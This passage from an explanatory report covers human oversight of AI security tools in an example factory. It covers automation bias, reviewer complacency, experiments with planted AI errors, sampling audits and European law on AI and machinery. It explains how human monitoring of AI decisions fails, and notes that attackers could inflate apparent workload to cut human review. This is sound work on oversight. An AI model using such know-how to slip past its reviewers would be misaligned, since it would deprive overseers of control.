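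How common automation bias is depends on who is reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real jobs, and all four studies that found no bias used experts. A plant's analysts may therefore do better than the average experiment suggests, unless the plant also gives them reason to hurry.

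People also stop looking, which researchers call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An analyst with a report to write will check software less often once it has worked well for months, which is a sensible use of her time on nearly every day.

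*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A plant therefore needs alarms to alert the reviewer, because people can't watch a screen effectively all night for one mistaken isolation.

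Operators who only monitor a process gradually lose the skill to control it. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall the less people use it. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned by running the process manually, and that their successors would never have that chance. Security may face the same problem. An analyst who has traced intrusions through raw logs can tell when an AI summary is implausible, but a recruit who has only read summaries may not be able to.

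Finally, someone who has been away from the process doesn't know its current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Suppose the software in the example plant isolates nine devices overnight and then crashes. The analyst who takes over has to work out which devices are cut off, why, and what depends on them before she can safely change anything. Because something has already gone wrong, she needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

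### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

If these mechanisms matter in practice, more automation should improve routine work but make people worse at coping when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation.

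Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
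| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show how consistently performance fell after a breakdown, but not by how much. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was strongest, at −0.90, when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. In the example plant, this would mean software that selects "cut the connection" rather than only scoring the laptop's session. The −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, and most of the 18 experiments used students, so it is weak support for leaving the choice to the analyst.

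Professionals may cope better with automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full simulator of a power plant. The crews' awareness of the situation increased with automation, and they did not get worse at handling failures. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also studied a complex control environment and found that more automation reduced perceived workload during both normal and disrupted operation. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation.

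Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve failed to close, but the computerised procedures that guided the crews kept working, and good software may well help people deal with a stuck valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software gives bad advice or becomes unavailable. They also note that the study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and that the crews' own ratings fit the predicted pattern. They consider the question open for complex workplaces.

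An exercise in which a factory's security analysts and their software defeat a simulated intruder shows that they can handle an attack. To test whether the analysts would notice a mistake by the software, the factory has to deliberately make the software's output wrong.

### Analysts who see an AI's verdict

Early research on security analysts focused on false alarms. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites studies, including one by Alahmadi and colleagues in 2022, which found that analysts learn to ignore types of alert that harmless local activity usually explains. Hospital staff have a similar problem. Between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid, and staff respond measurably more slowly to the real ones. It is reasonable for analysts to ignore alerts that are usually harmless, but they can then miss an intruder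 who sets one off.

A more recent experiment tested the effect of having an AI agent sort the alerts first. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 professional security analysts to each judge 25 suspicious emails reported by Microsoft employees. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A control group saw the emails in random order without any mention of AI. A third group saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know about the ordering.

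The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious, each with a plausible justification taken from a similar message.

| Email | Analysts' error | Rate with the agent's verdict | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | Called it harmless | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, agent right | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |
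| Malicious, agent wrong | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |

The agent helped when it was right, particularly by reducing false alarms. But when it wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the attack. They had some reason to trust it, because Bono had told them that 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, so an analyst with no other evidence would earn an average of 0.95 points by accepting a "harmless" verdict and 0.2 by rejecting it.

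Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, based partly on the fact that they spent 53% more time than the control group on malicious emails. But the evidence on mistaken "malicious" verdicts is weak. The difference between 54% and 48% is small, but each group had about 50 analysts, who each saw one such email, so the true difference could be around 25 percentage points. The study used only five different emails as planted false alarms, and even the control group misjudged about half of them.

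These mistaken "malicious" verdicts matter most for anyone approving isolations, because the person who approves a PLC's isolation is there mainly to stop a mistaken one. In this experiment, people who saw a mistaken "malicious" verdict agreed with it more often than not. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed in their model that analysts wrongly confirm only 5% of false alarms. Judging emails is different from judging PLCs, and a factory analyst can phone the shift supervisor, but a plant shouldn't assume a rate near 5% without testing.

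Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent considers harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono supports this because analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway, but his own figures suggest that they would also catch some of its mistakes. Out of 1,000 "harmless" verdicts, about 50 would be wrong, and closing the emails unread would miss all 50. Analysts who saw the verdicts would catch about 27 and raise about 130 false alarms. Analysts who judged the emails without seeing the verdicts would catch about 42 but raise about 330 false alarms. Whether the extra catches are worth the work depends on how much harm a missed attack would do.

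The experiment has other limits. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The control group saw emails in random order, while the analysts using the agent always saw the emails it had wrongly cleared after the ones it had flagged, so tiredness could explain part of the gap. The analysts also used the agent only briefly, so they had not seen the months of good performance that could make them complacent.

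Other studies offer a plant less evidence about errors. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an earlier Microsoft trial in which 149 novices worked 25.9% faster with its AI assistant and were 7% more accurate. This was another case of a vendor testing its own product, and accuracy can rise on average while falling in the cases where the assistant is wrong. The survey also covers a ten-month field study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who most often asked GPT-4 to explain commands.

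Bono mentions no OT staff among his participants, and judging emails requires no knowledge of a production line. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment on simulated alerts with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students from IT security. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves it for future work. The results therefore apply most directly to the plant's office systems. A control engineer might notice more easily than these participants that a device was isolated by mistake, or might trust the security software more because security isn't her field.

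### Sending fewer cases to a busy reviewer

Most systems choose cases for human review based only on the case itself, such as its risk or the model's uncertainty. Conklin and colleagues propose considering the reviewer's workload as well. In their example, a submarine technician operates the combat system while also monitoring the cybersecurity of nearly 1,000 connected devices and systems. The technician might review an alert fully during a quiet passage but barely look at the same alert in a crowded strait.

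The proposed system estimates the crew's workload from what the vessel is doing, because sensors on the technician's body would be intrusive on a submarine. For example, it counts more than 15 tracked contacts, or three or more manoeuvres in an hour, as high load. It separately estimates exposure to attack, which rises when outside communications are active. For each case, the system then chooses one of four treatments: handle it automatically and keep a record, ask the technician to check the riskiest step, ask for a full review, or pass it to specialists ashore if there is a connection.

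In the example plant, the equivalent signs might be a line changeover, a run of process alarms or several open security cases. While the control engineer was dealing with an oven fault, the software would hold back low-value questions and ask her only about the PLC. If a supplier were logged in at the same time, the software would lower its threshold for interrupting her.

Nobody has yet shown that this works. Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that such signs predict how well people review, as "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". The thresholds still need to be calibrated against people's actual performance. Measuring workload more directly is also difficult. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, surveyed research on manufacturing and found no reliable method of assessing mental workload across different workplaces, and no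 publicly documented, validated system that combines live measurements of workers with changes to their tasks and feedback from the workers themselves.

The proposal could also give attackers a new target, because someone who can make the crew look busy can reduce the number of cases that people see. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals from the workload estimate for this reason, including the volume of alerts unrelated to cybersecurity, but elsewhere they include the volume of alerts in their estimate of capacity. They also acknowledge that handling more cases automatically could make people complacent, so they would keep every automatically handled case for audit and regularly force people to review a sample. A plant can do both now without estimating anyone's workload.

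### Auditing a thousand decisions a day

Random sampling lets a few people check software's work even when it makes far more decisions than they could read. Suppose the example plant's software makes 1,000 decisions a day, including routine upkeep, blocked connections and closed alerts. An analyst picks 300 at random, investigates each one and finds no errors.

If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions would be

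0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%.

As in the staged rollout, 300 correct decisions in a row put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. That still allows ten errors a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or one error a day, would take about 3,000 correct decisions in a row. The required sample hardly depends on how many decisions the software makes, so the share that needs auditing falls as a plant grows.

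At ten decisions a day and 15 minutes each, a sample of 300 takes 75 hours of work over 30 days. If the plant changes the software or the way it works, it has to start a new count because the old sample no longer describes the current system.

The calculation assumes that the analyst recognises every error she sees. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict caught only 54% of the emails it had wrongly cleared. If she does the same and finds no errors in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.8% instead of 1%. The plant can reduce this problem by having her judge the sampled cases before she sees the software's decisions.

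Sampling is a poor way to find rare, severe errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and one in 10,000 would stop the paint line or let an intruder reach it. That is about 37 severe errors a year. An audit of ten decisions a day has only about a 31% chance of including at least one of them in a year, so in most years the auditors would report none.

For that reason, people should review every action that could cause serious harm, such as isolating a PLC or an operator's screen. There is only about one such action a day, so analysts have time to review them all. Serious threats that the software missed are harder to find, because an alert about a real intruder may look like 100 harmless ones when the software closes it. So whenever the plant confirms an attack, analysts should search back through the alerts the software closed.

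### Planted errors

An audit measures the software's mistakes. To measure how well reviewers catch them, the plant can slip known errors into their work, as Bono did. For example, it might propose isolating a laptop whose booked visit appears in the calendar but not in the summary, or attach a false maintenance ticket to a simulated attack. The gate between the software and the network switches must discard the analyst's decisions on these test cases so that a test can't stop a production line.

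The tests need to include both wrong and correct recommendations, because an analyst who rejected every proposed isolation would catch all the mistaken ones but also let real intrusions continue.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers miss errors. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their measured miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. That range includes 17%, the miss rate at which the paint line should stop waiting for a person. Catching 90 of 100 would narrow the range to about 5% to 18%, almost entirely below that threshold. If the three analysts each received two planted errors a week, the plant would have 100 results in about 17 weeks. However, it would have to combine their scores, which could hide one analyst who misses far more than the others.

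Asking analysts how carefully they check is much quicker than testing them, but less reliable. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed security staff about language models and warns that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check the models' output.

Bainbridge also warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors carry the same risk, which a factory can reduce by telling staff that tests occur, keeping them infrequent and revealing each one as soon as the analyst has answered. Until then, staff need to treat every case as real. If tests become common, people will either look for them, which inflates the catch rate, or dismiss a real attack as another test.

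Planted errors may also improve reviewers' performance. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors in training became better at spotting them later. Planted errors will help in this way only if the factory uses the results to teach. An analyst who loses a bonus for missing one will probably protect herself by rejecting more proposals, whether or not they are wrong.

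### Working conditions that make review easier

An analyst can review the logs and the calendar and record her own view before she sees the software's recommendation. Bono's results support this indirectly, since analysts who saw no verdict missed far fewer of the attacks that the agent had cleared. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first partly counters the influence of a recommendation, although people like such systems less. According to Conklin and colleagues, the researchers who ran the field study of 45 analysts also concluded that systems should show evidence rather than recommendations. This approach takes more time and produces more false alarms, so it suits the PLC better than a spare camera.

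**Manual drills.** Bainbridge suggests giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or simulator practice where that isn't practical. Experiments support this, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes returning control to people at intervals as one of the well-established ways of preventing complacency. For the analysts, a drill could mean investigating a recent case from the raw logs with the AI switched off, then comparing their answer with the AI's. Drills should also include events that the written procedures don't cover, since Bainbridge notes that it is ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

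**Limits on approvals.** Sterz and colleagues list time pressure and exhaustion among the factors that undermine oversight, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review links complacency to competing tasks. Neither gives a safe number of approvals per shift. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, a reviewer can complete 24 in six hours. The plant could start with that limit and lower it if reviewers catch fewer planted errors late in the shift. It must also decide in advance what the software does with requests over the limit. Reviewing even a short queue can be dull, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops, recommends giving reviewers stimulating tasks and some autonomy.

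**Joint review by analysts and operators.** In the earlier approval example, the control engineer's knowledge of the oven changed the decision, and the analyst could not have supplied it. The argument for joint review is therefore strong where each person knows something different, but the benefit depends on their judging separately. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors independently will both miss only 4%, but they may both miss nearly 20% if they read the same misleading summary or each assumes that the other has checked. Each should therefore write down a judgement before they talk.

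**Authority to stop the system without penalty.** Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to explain a decision encourages care, but that someone who must file a report each time she overrules the software may stop overruling it. A plant could require the same short explanation for approvals and rejections, and promise that nobody will be penalized for stopping the system in good faith. It should also test whether analysts act on that promise, because those who have never seen anyone use the stop may not believe it. Sterz and colleagues offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, but the practice has little downside beyond an occasional unnecessary stop.

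### The time all this takes

One objection is that checking the software uses up the hours it was meant to save. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators kept making the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Steve Tidwell, a threat manager in the aerospace and defence industry, argues in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* (2026) that people can't audit reasoning at machine speed and end up as a "rubber stamp" that only adds delay. He would have them audit the rules and limits on AI agents instead of individual transactions.

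He offers no data, but his argument against having people approve every decision is persuasive. It is weaker against having them review a sample, since they don't have to keep up with the machine. Somebody also has to look at individual decisions to find out whether the rules are working.

The workload also looks manageable in the example plant if the software groups alerts well. The figures below are assumptions for one working day.

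| Work | Analyst hours |
|---|---|
| Judging 20 grouped cases | 5.0 |
| Auditing ten randomly chosen automatic decisions | 2.5 |
| Reviewing the one action that affects production | 0.5 |
| Planted errors, at six a week | 0.3 |
| Drills, at an hour a week for each analyst | 0.6 |
| Total | 8.9 |

The last four rows total 3.9 hours, compared with the 45 hours a day that grouping the alerts saves. That total is also below the roughly 11 hours of work that the three analysts can do while still picking up new cases promptly. The table leaves out the time that control engineers and operators would also need to give.

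If poor grouping left the team short of time, they would probably drop the audits and drills first, because nothing visibly breaks when people skip them. The plant could still automate less, for example by switching off a noisy detector or withdrawing the software's permission to isolate certain devices until someone has time to check its work. Bainbridge expected successful automation to require more investment in people, because they get less practice when they have to step in less often.

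## What laws and standards require of human oversight

No major European law on AI, machinery or cybersecurity requires a factory to have a person approve each security action. The laws do require some measures that help people keep control, such as stop controls, records and management accountability for compliance. Many of these duties fall on the companies that make machines and software, so the controls a plant has depend largely on what it buys. We assume for now that the example plant is in the European Union.

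### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's article on human oversight covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system, usually the company that develops it, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the provider must enable those people to do.

| What the overseer must be able to do | In the example plant |
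|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | She knows that the detector has never seen a maintenance shutdown |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept the software's verdict |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of an attack |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can lift the block on a laptop |
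| Interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state" | She can switch off the response software without releasing devices it has already isolated |

The provider must meet these five requirements only "as appropriate and proportionate", and none of them requires a person to approve an action beforehand. A system with a human on the loop could meet all of them. The same article does require approval for software that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

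The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a particular psychological bias, automation bias, but awareness is a fairly weak remedy for it. A warning would not have given the analysts in Bono's experiment any new evidence about the emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the example plant, the vendor can explain the danger, but the plant decides whether an analyst gets 108 seconds or 15 minutes for each case. The Act requires the organisation using a high-risk system to ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support, but does not specify how much time they need.

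### Does Article 14 apply to factory security?

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not manufacturing, such as stamping suspension arms.

Security tools largely fall outside the Act's high-risk category, even at a power company. Recital 55 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the safety components of critical infrastructure. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not impose duties by itself. The Commission's example of a tool that is not high-risk is software that monitors a grid's communications and alerts security staff. But that software runs separately from the systems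 that control the grid, so the example doesn't settle the status of a tool that can disconnect a controller. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines count "controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function" as a safety function. It might therefore be hard to describe a tool that could switch off a safety controller as purely for cybersecurity.

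Factories come under the AI Act mainly through machinery law. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply directly, and Article 14 is not among them. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including human oversight. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, and their wording will determine what machine builders must do.

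The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines the term more narrowly. Under it, a component must both be intended for a safety function and be dangerous if it fails. It must also be sold separately, and the machine must be able to work without it.

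### Two security tools

A plant might buy AI software whose only action is to block a device, such as a laptop or a PLC, at the network switch. The vendor sells it to keep intruders out, and it is not part of any machine, so it is probably not a safety component under either definition. The plant would then have no duty to supervise it under Article 14 or the coming machinery rules.

This reasoning is weakest on the part of the AI Act's definition that concerns dangerous failures, because a mistaken block on the maintenance computer could hide the oven's airflow readings and endanger workers. The vendor could answer that its software is not a component of the oven. That seems right if the software is a separate product, but less so if the oven's manufacturer builds it in.

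The AI Act still requires a company using this tool to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, although since the Omnibus the company need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Training the three analysts on how the detector fails would be a sensible way to comply.

The Machinery Regulation also requires that losing a network connection "shall not lead to hazardous situations", so the builder of a new oven has to make disconnection safe, whoever or whatever causes it. Disconnection may still ruin the batch inside. The conveyor's controller dates from 2012, before the requirement, so the plant has to check for itself what happens when the controller loses its connection.

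Security software that can stop a press performs a safety function if the vendor sells it to prevent tampered commands from injuring someone. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an independent body to assess the software if it also learns from data and ensures that safety function. The oversight requirements due by August 2028 would then also be relevant.

The vendor might instead say that the stop is meant only to contain intruders, and that a separate safety system protects workers. This could keep the tool out of the stricter category, so vendors have a reason to describe their products narrowly. The description won't help much if a mistaken stop is itself dangerous, for instance because it leaves solvent-coated parts in a hot oven.

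Installing an automated security tool can also change a plant's legal duties. A digital change that the machine's manufacturer did not plan may count as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk and so requires new guards or other protective measures. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A plant that connects a stop function to an old press could therefore legally become a machine manufacturer.

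### Machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation has rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings if doing so could create a hazard, even while the system is learning. So a controller that learns to save gas could adjust the oven's temperature but not raise the 220°C safety limit.

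A machine whose software performs safety functions must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must be kept for five years. These records are meant to show authorities that the machine complies, so a plant that wants to use them in its own investigations should arrange access when it buys the machine.

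Two of the regulation's ergonomic principles apply to supervision. Designers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which fits Bainbridge's warning about watching for rare events. Where relevant, a self-learning machine should also tell operators what it is going to do and why, though neither principle requires operators to approve the action first.

The various European rules start at different times.

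| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation as a whole |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, and the matching additions for machinery |

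AI systems placed on the market before the AI Act's high-risk requirements take effect are generally exempt from them until their design changes significantly. A factory that keeps equipment for 15 years could therefore run an exempt system into the 2040s.

### Automatic updates

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with software or a data connection. Where applicable, manufacturers must enable automatic security updates by default, with an easy way to switch them off and an option to postpone them. Recital 56 makes an exception for professional networks, especially industrial ones "where an automatic update could cause interference with operations". Manufacturers must still tell users about vulnerabilities and supply the fixes without delay.

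In the example plant, the maker of a PLC can therefore leave automatic installation off, and the engineers can install updates in stages. The Act permits that choice but doesn't require a person to make it. The allowance is also somewhat uncertain, because the binding annex requires automatic updates only "where applicable" and the industrial example is in a recital. A barcode scanner sold to both shops and factories could reasonably arrive with automatic updates switched on, so the plant should check the settings of every new device type.

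Firewalls and intrusion-prevention systems sold as such also need a third-party assessment. All products must minimise their own negative impact on the availability of services from other devices or networks. This wording could cover an intrusion-prevention tool that needlessly cuts off a server, in which case vendors would have to design their tools to limit mistaken blocks. Legislators may, however, have been thinking of hijacked cameras that flood a network with traffic.

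Products must also record relevant internal activity, although users can opt out. A plant that opts out to save storage may later be unable to find out why the software acted.

### Managers and incident reports under NIS2

NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), comes closest to regulating how the plant itself handles security. It covers makers of motor vehicles and their parts, other transport equipment, machinery, electrical equipment, electronics and medical devices. It mostly applies to medium-sized and large companies, and details vary because each country puts it into national law.

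*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* requires management bodies, under Article 20, to "approve the cybersecurity risk-management measures" and oversee how the company carries them out. Managers "can be held liable" for infringements and must take training. According to Eduverse's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*, Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, including a minimum list of ten. Human approval of individual actions is not on that list.

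This is close to what Sharma and Pursiainen call human-in-command. The directors don't have to approve each laptop's isolation, but they should have approved the policy that lets software isolate laptops. If an analyst widened the software's permissions without telling anyone, the managers would struggle to show that they were overseeing it. A plant could reasonably give its directors the table of permitted actions, the caps, and the latest results from audits and planted errors.

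Article 23, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, requires the company to notify the authorities "without undue delay" of any incident with a significant impact on its services. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. It must state in the early warning whether it suspects a malicious act, and the final report covers the likely root cause.

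The directive's definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of services, whether or not an attacker caused them. If security software isolates the paint line's PLC by mistake and production stops for two days, the plant may have to report its own software's action as an incident.

Nobody can write such a report from a log that says only "device isolated, 02:10". The record of an automatic decision should include:

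- the alert and the data behind it
- the software version and the rule or score that triggered the action
- what the software did, to which devices, and what stopped working as a result
- whether the software asked anyone, who answered and when
- who reversed or confirmed the action, and why

The 24 hours start when the company becomes aware of the incident. If software blocks an intruder on Friday night and nobody opens the alert until Monday, the company might argue that it became aware on Monday. An authority might reply that a company with nobody to read its alerts is not managing its risks properly. The company can avoid this dispute by having the software page someone whenever it takes a serious automatic action.

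### The essential-functions rule in IEC 62443

The IEC 62443 standards address automatic isolation more directly than any of these laws do. Part 3-3, which covers system security requirements, has a general rule that security measures must not harm the essential functions of a high-availability control system unless a risk assessment supports doing so. Essential functions maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. They include safety functions, process control, and the operator's ability to view and operate the process.

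The earlier proposal to block the maintenance computer would have deprived the oven's operator of her airflow readings, which are part of her view of the process. Under the rule, the plant should not use that block while the oven is running unless a risk assessment has justified it, perhaps because someone can read a gauge on the oven instead. Cutting off only the outside login would be acceptable, since the oven doesn't need it.

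The rule applies equally to people and software. An analyst who approves a harmful block violates it, while software can isolate a spare camera without human approval and still comply. Like CISA, the standard also calls for essential functions to continue when a zone is cut off from the rest of the network.

IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a contract, customer or regulator makes it binding. The example plant could require compliance with it when it next buys security software, and ask the vendor to show which essential functions each automatic action could affect.

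### The United States and Japan

An ordinary American car parts plant has mostly voluntary guidance on human oversight, such as NIST's OT guide and the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners. Electricity companies must follow cybersecurity standards, but these do not cover factories in general. Workplace safety law still applies, so an employer could be held responsible if an automatic stop injured someone, whether or not a person had approved it.

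American law on incidents focuses on reporting. Listed companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors. A 2022 law directs CISA to require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours. The rules CISA proposed in 2024 would cover makers of transportation equipment. A plant would need much the same logs for these reports as for NIS2.

Japan also relies heavily on guidance. Its economy ministry published voluntary security guidelines for factory systems in 2022, and its 2025 AI law sets no fines for companies that use AI badly. Japanese robot makers that sell in Europe will still have to meet the Machinery Regulation. If they build one version for all markets, factories in Japan and the United States may get some of the same stop controls and logs without any law requiring them.

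### Who pays for a mistaken isolation

If the software wrongly isolates the paint line's PLC and causes the $100,000 loss assumed earlier, the vendor, the integrator and the plant could each have a truthful defense. The vendor can argue that the plant switched on automatic isolation for PLCs against the vendor's advice. The integrator, which installed the software and connected it to the network, can say that it followed the plant's specification. The plant can answer that it could not check how the model reached its score.

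The safety and security laws assign duties but do not settle who is liable when an automated system wrongly stops a machine. European product liability law makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault. The European Commission's draft, *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), notes that a lack of security updates after sale could trigger this liability. The revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. But only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. A worker injured by a wrong stop might have a claim against the vendor, but the plant would have to recover the cost of scrapped parts and lost production through its contract or national law.

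The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage shows how far a customer's losses can exceed the liability limit in a vendor's contract. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court that October, claiming losses of more than $500 million. CrowdStrike maintained that its contract limited any liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025, a judge allowed Delta to pursue claims including gross negligence and computer trespass, but did not decide who should pay. Because the dispute concerned a faulty update, it offers only limited guidance on liability when a model misjudges an attack.

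Human approval makes responsibility even harder to assign. If an analyst clicked "approve", the vendor will say that the plant made the decision. That is fair if she had the time and information to refuse, but not if the vendor's summary left out a relevant maintenance ticket. A log of what she saw would help show whether she had that information, but the vendor may hold the log.

The plant has the most influence over these questions before it signs the contract. The contract can specify who chooses the permitted actions, who tests them after an update, and who may change the default settings. It should also give the plant access to the decision logs and set a liability cap that reflects the cost of a production stoppage, since a cap equal to one year's licence fee might not cover an hour of lost production.
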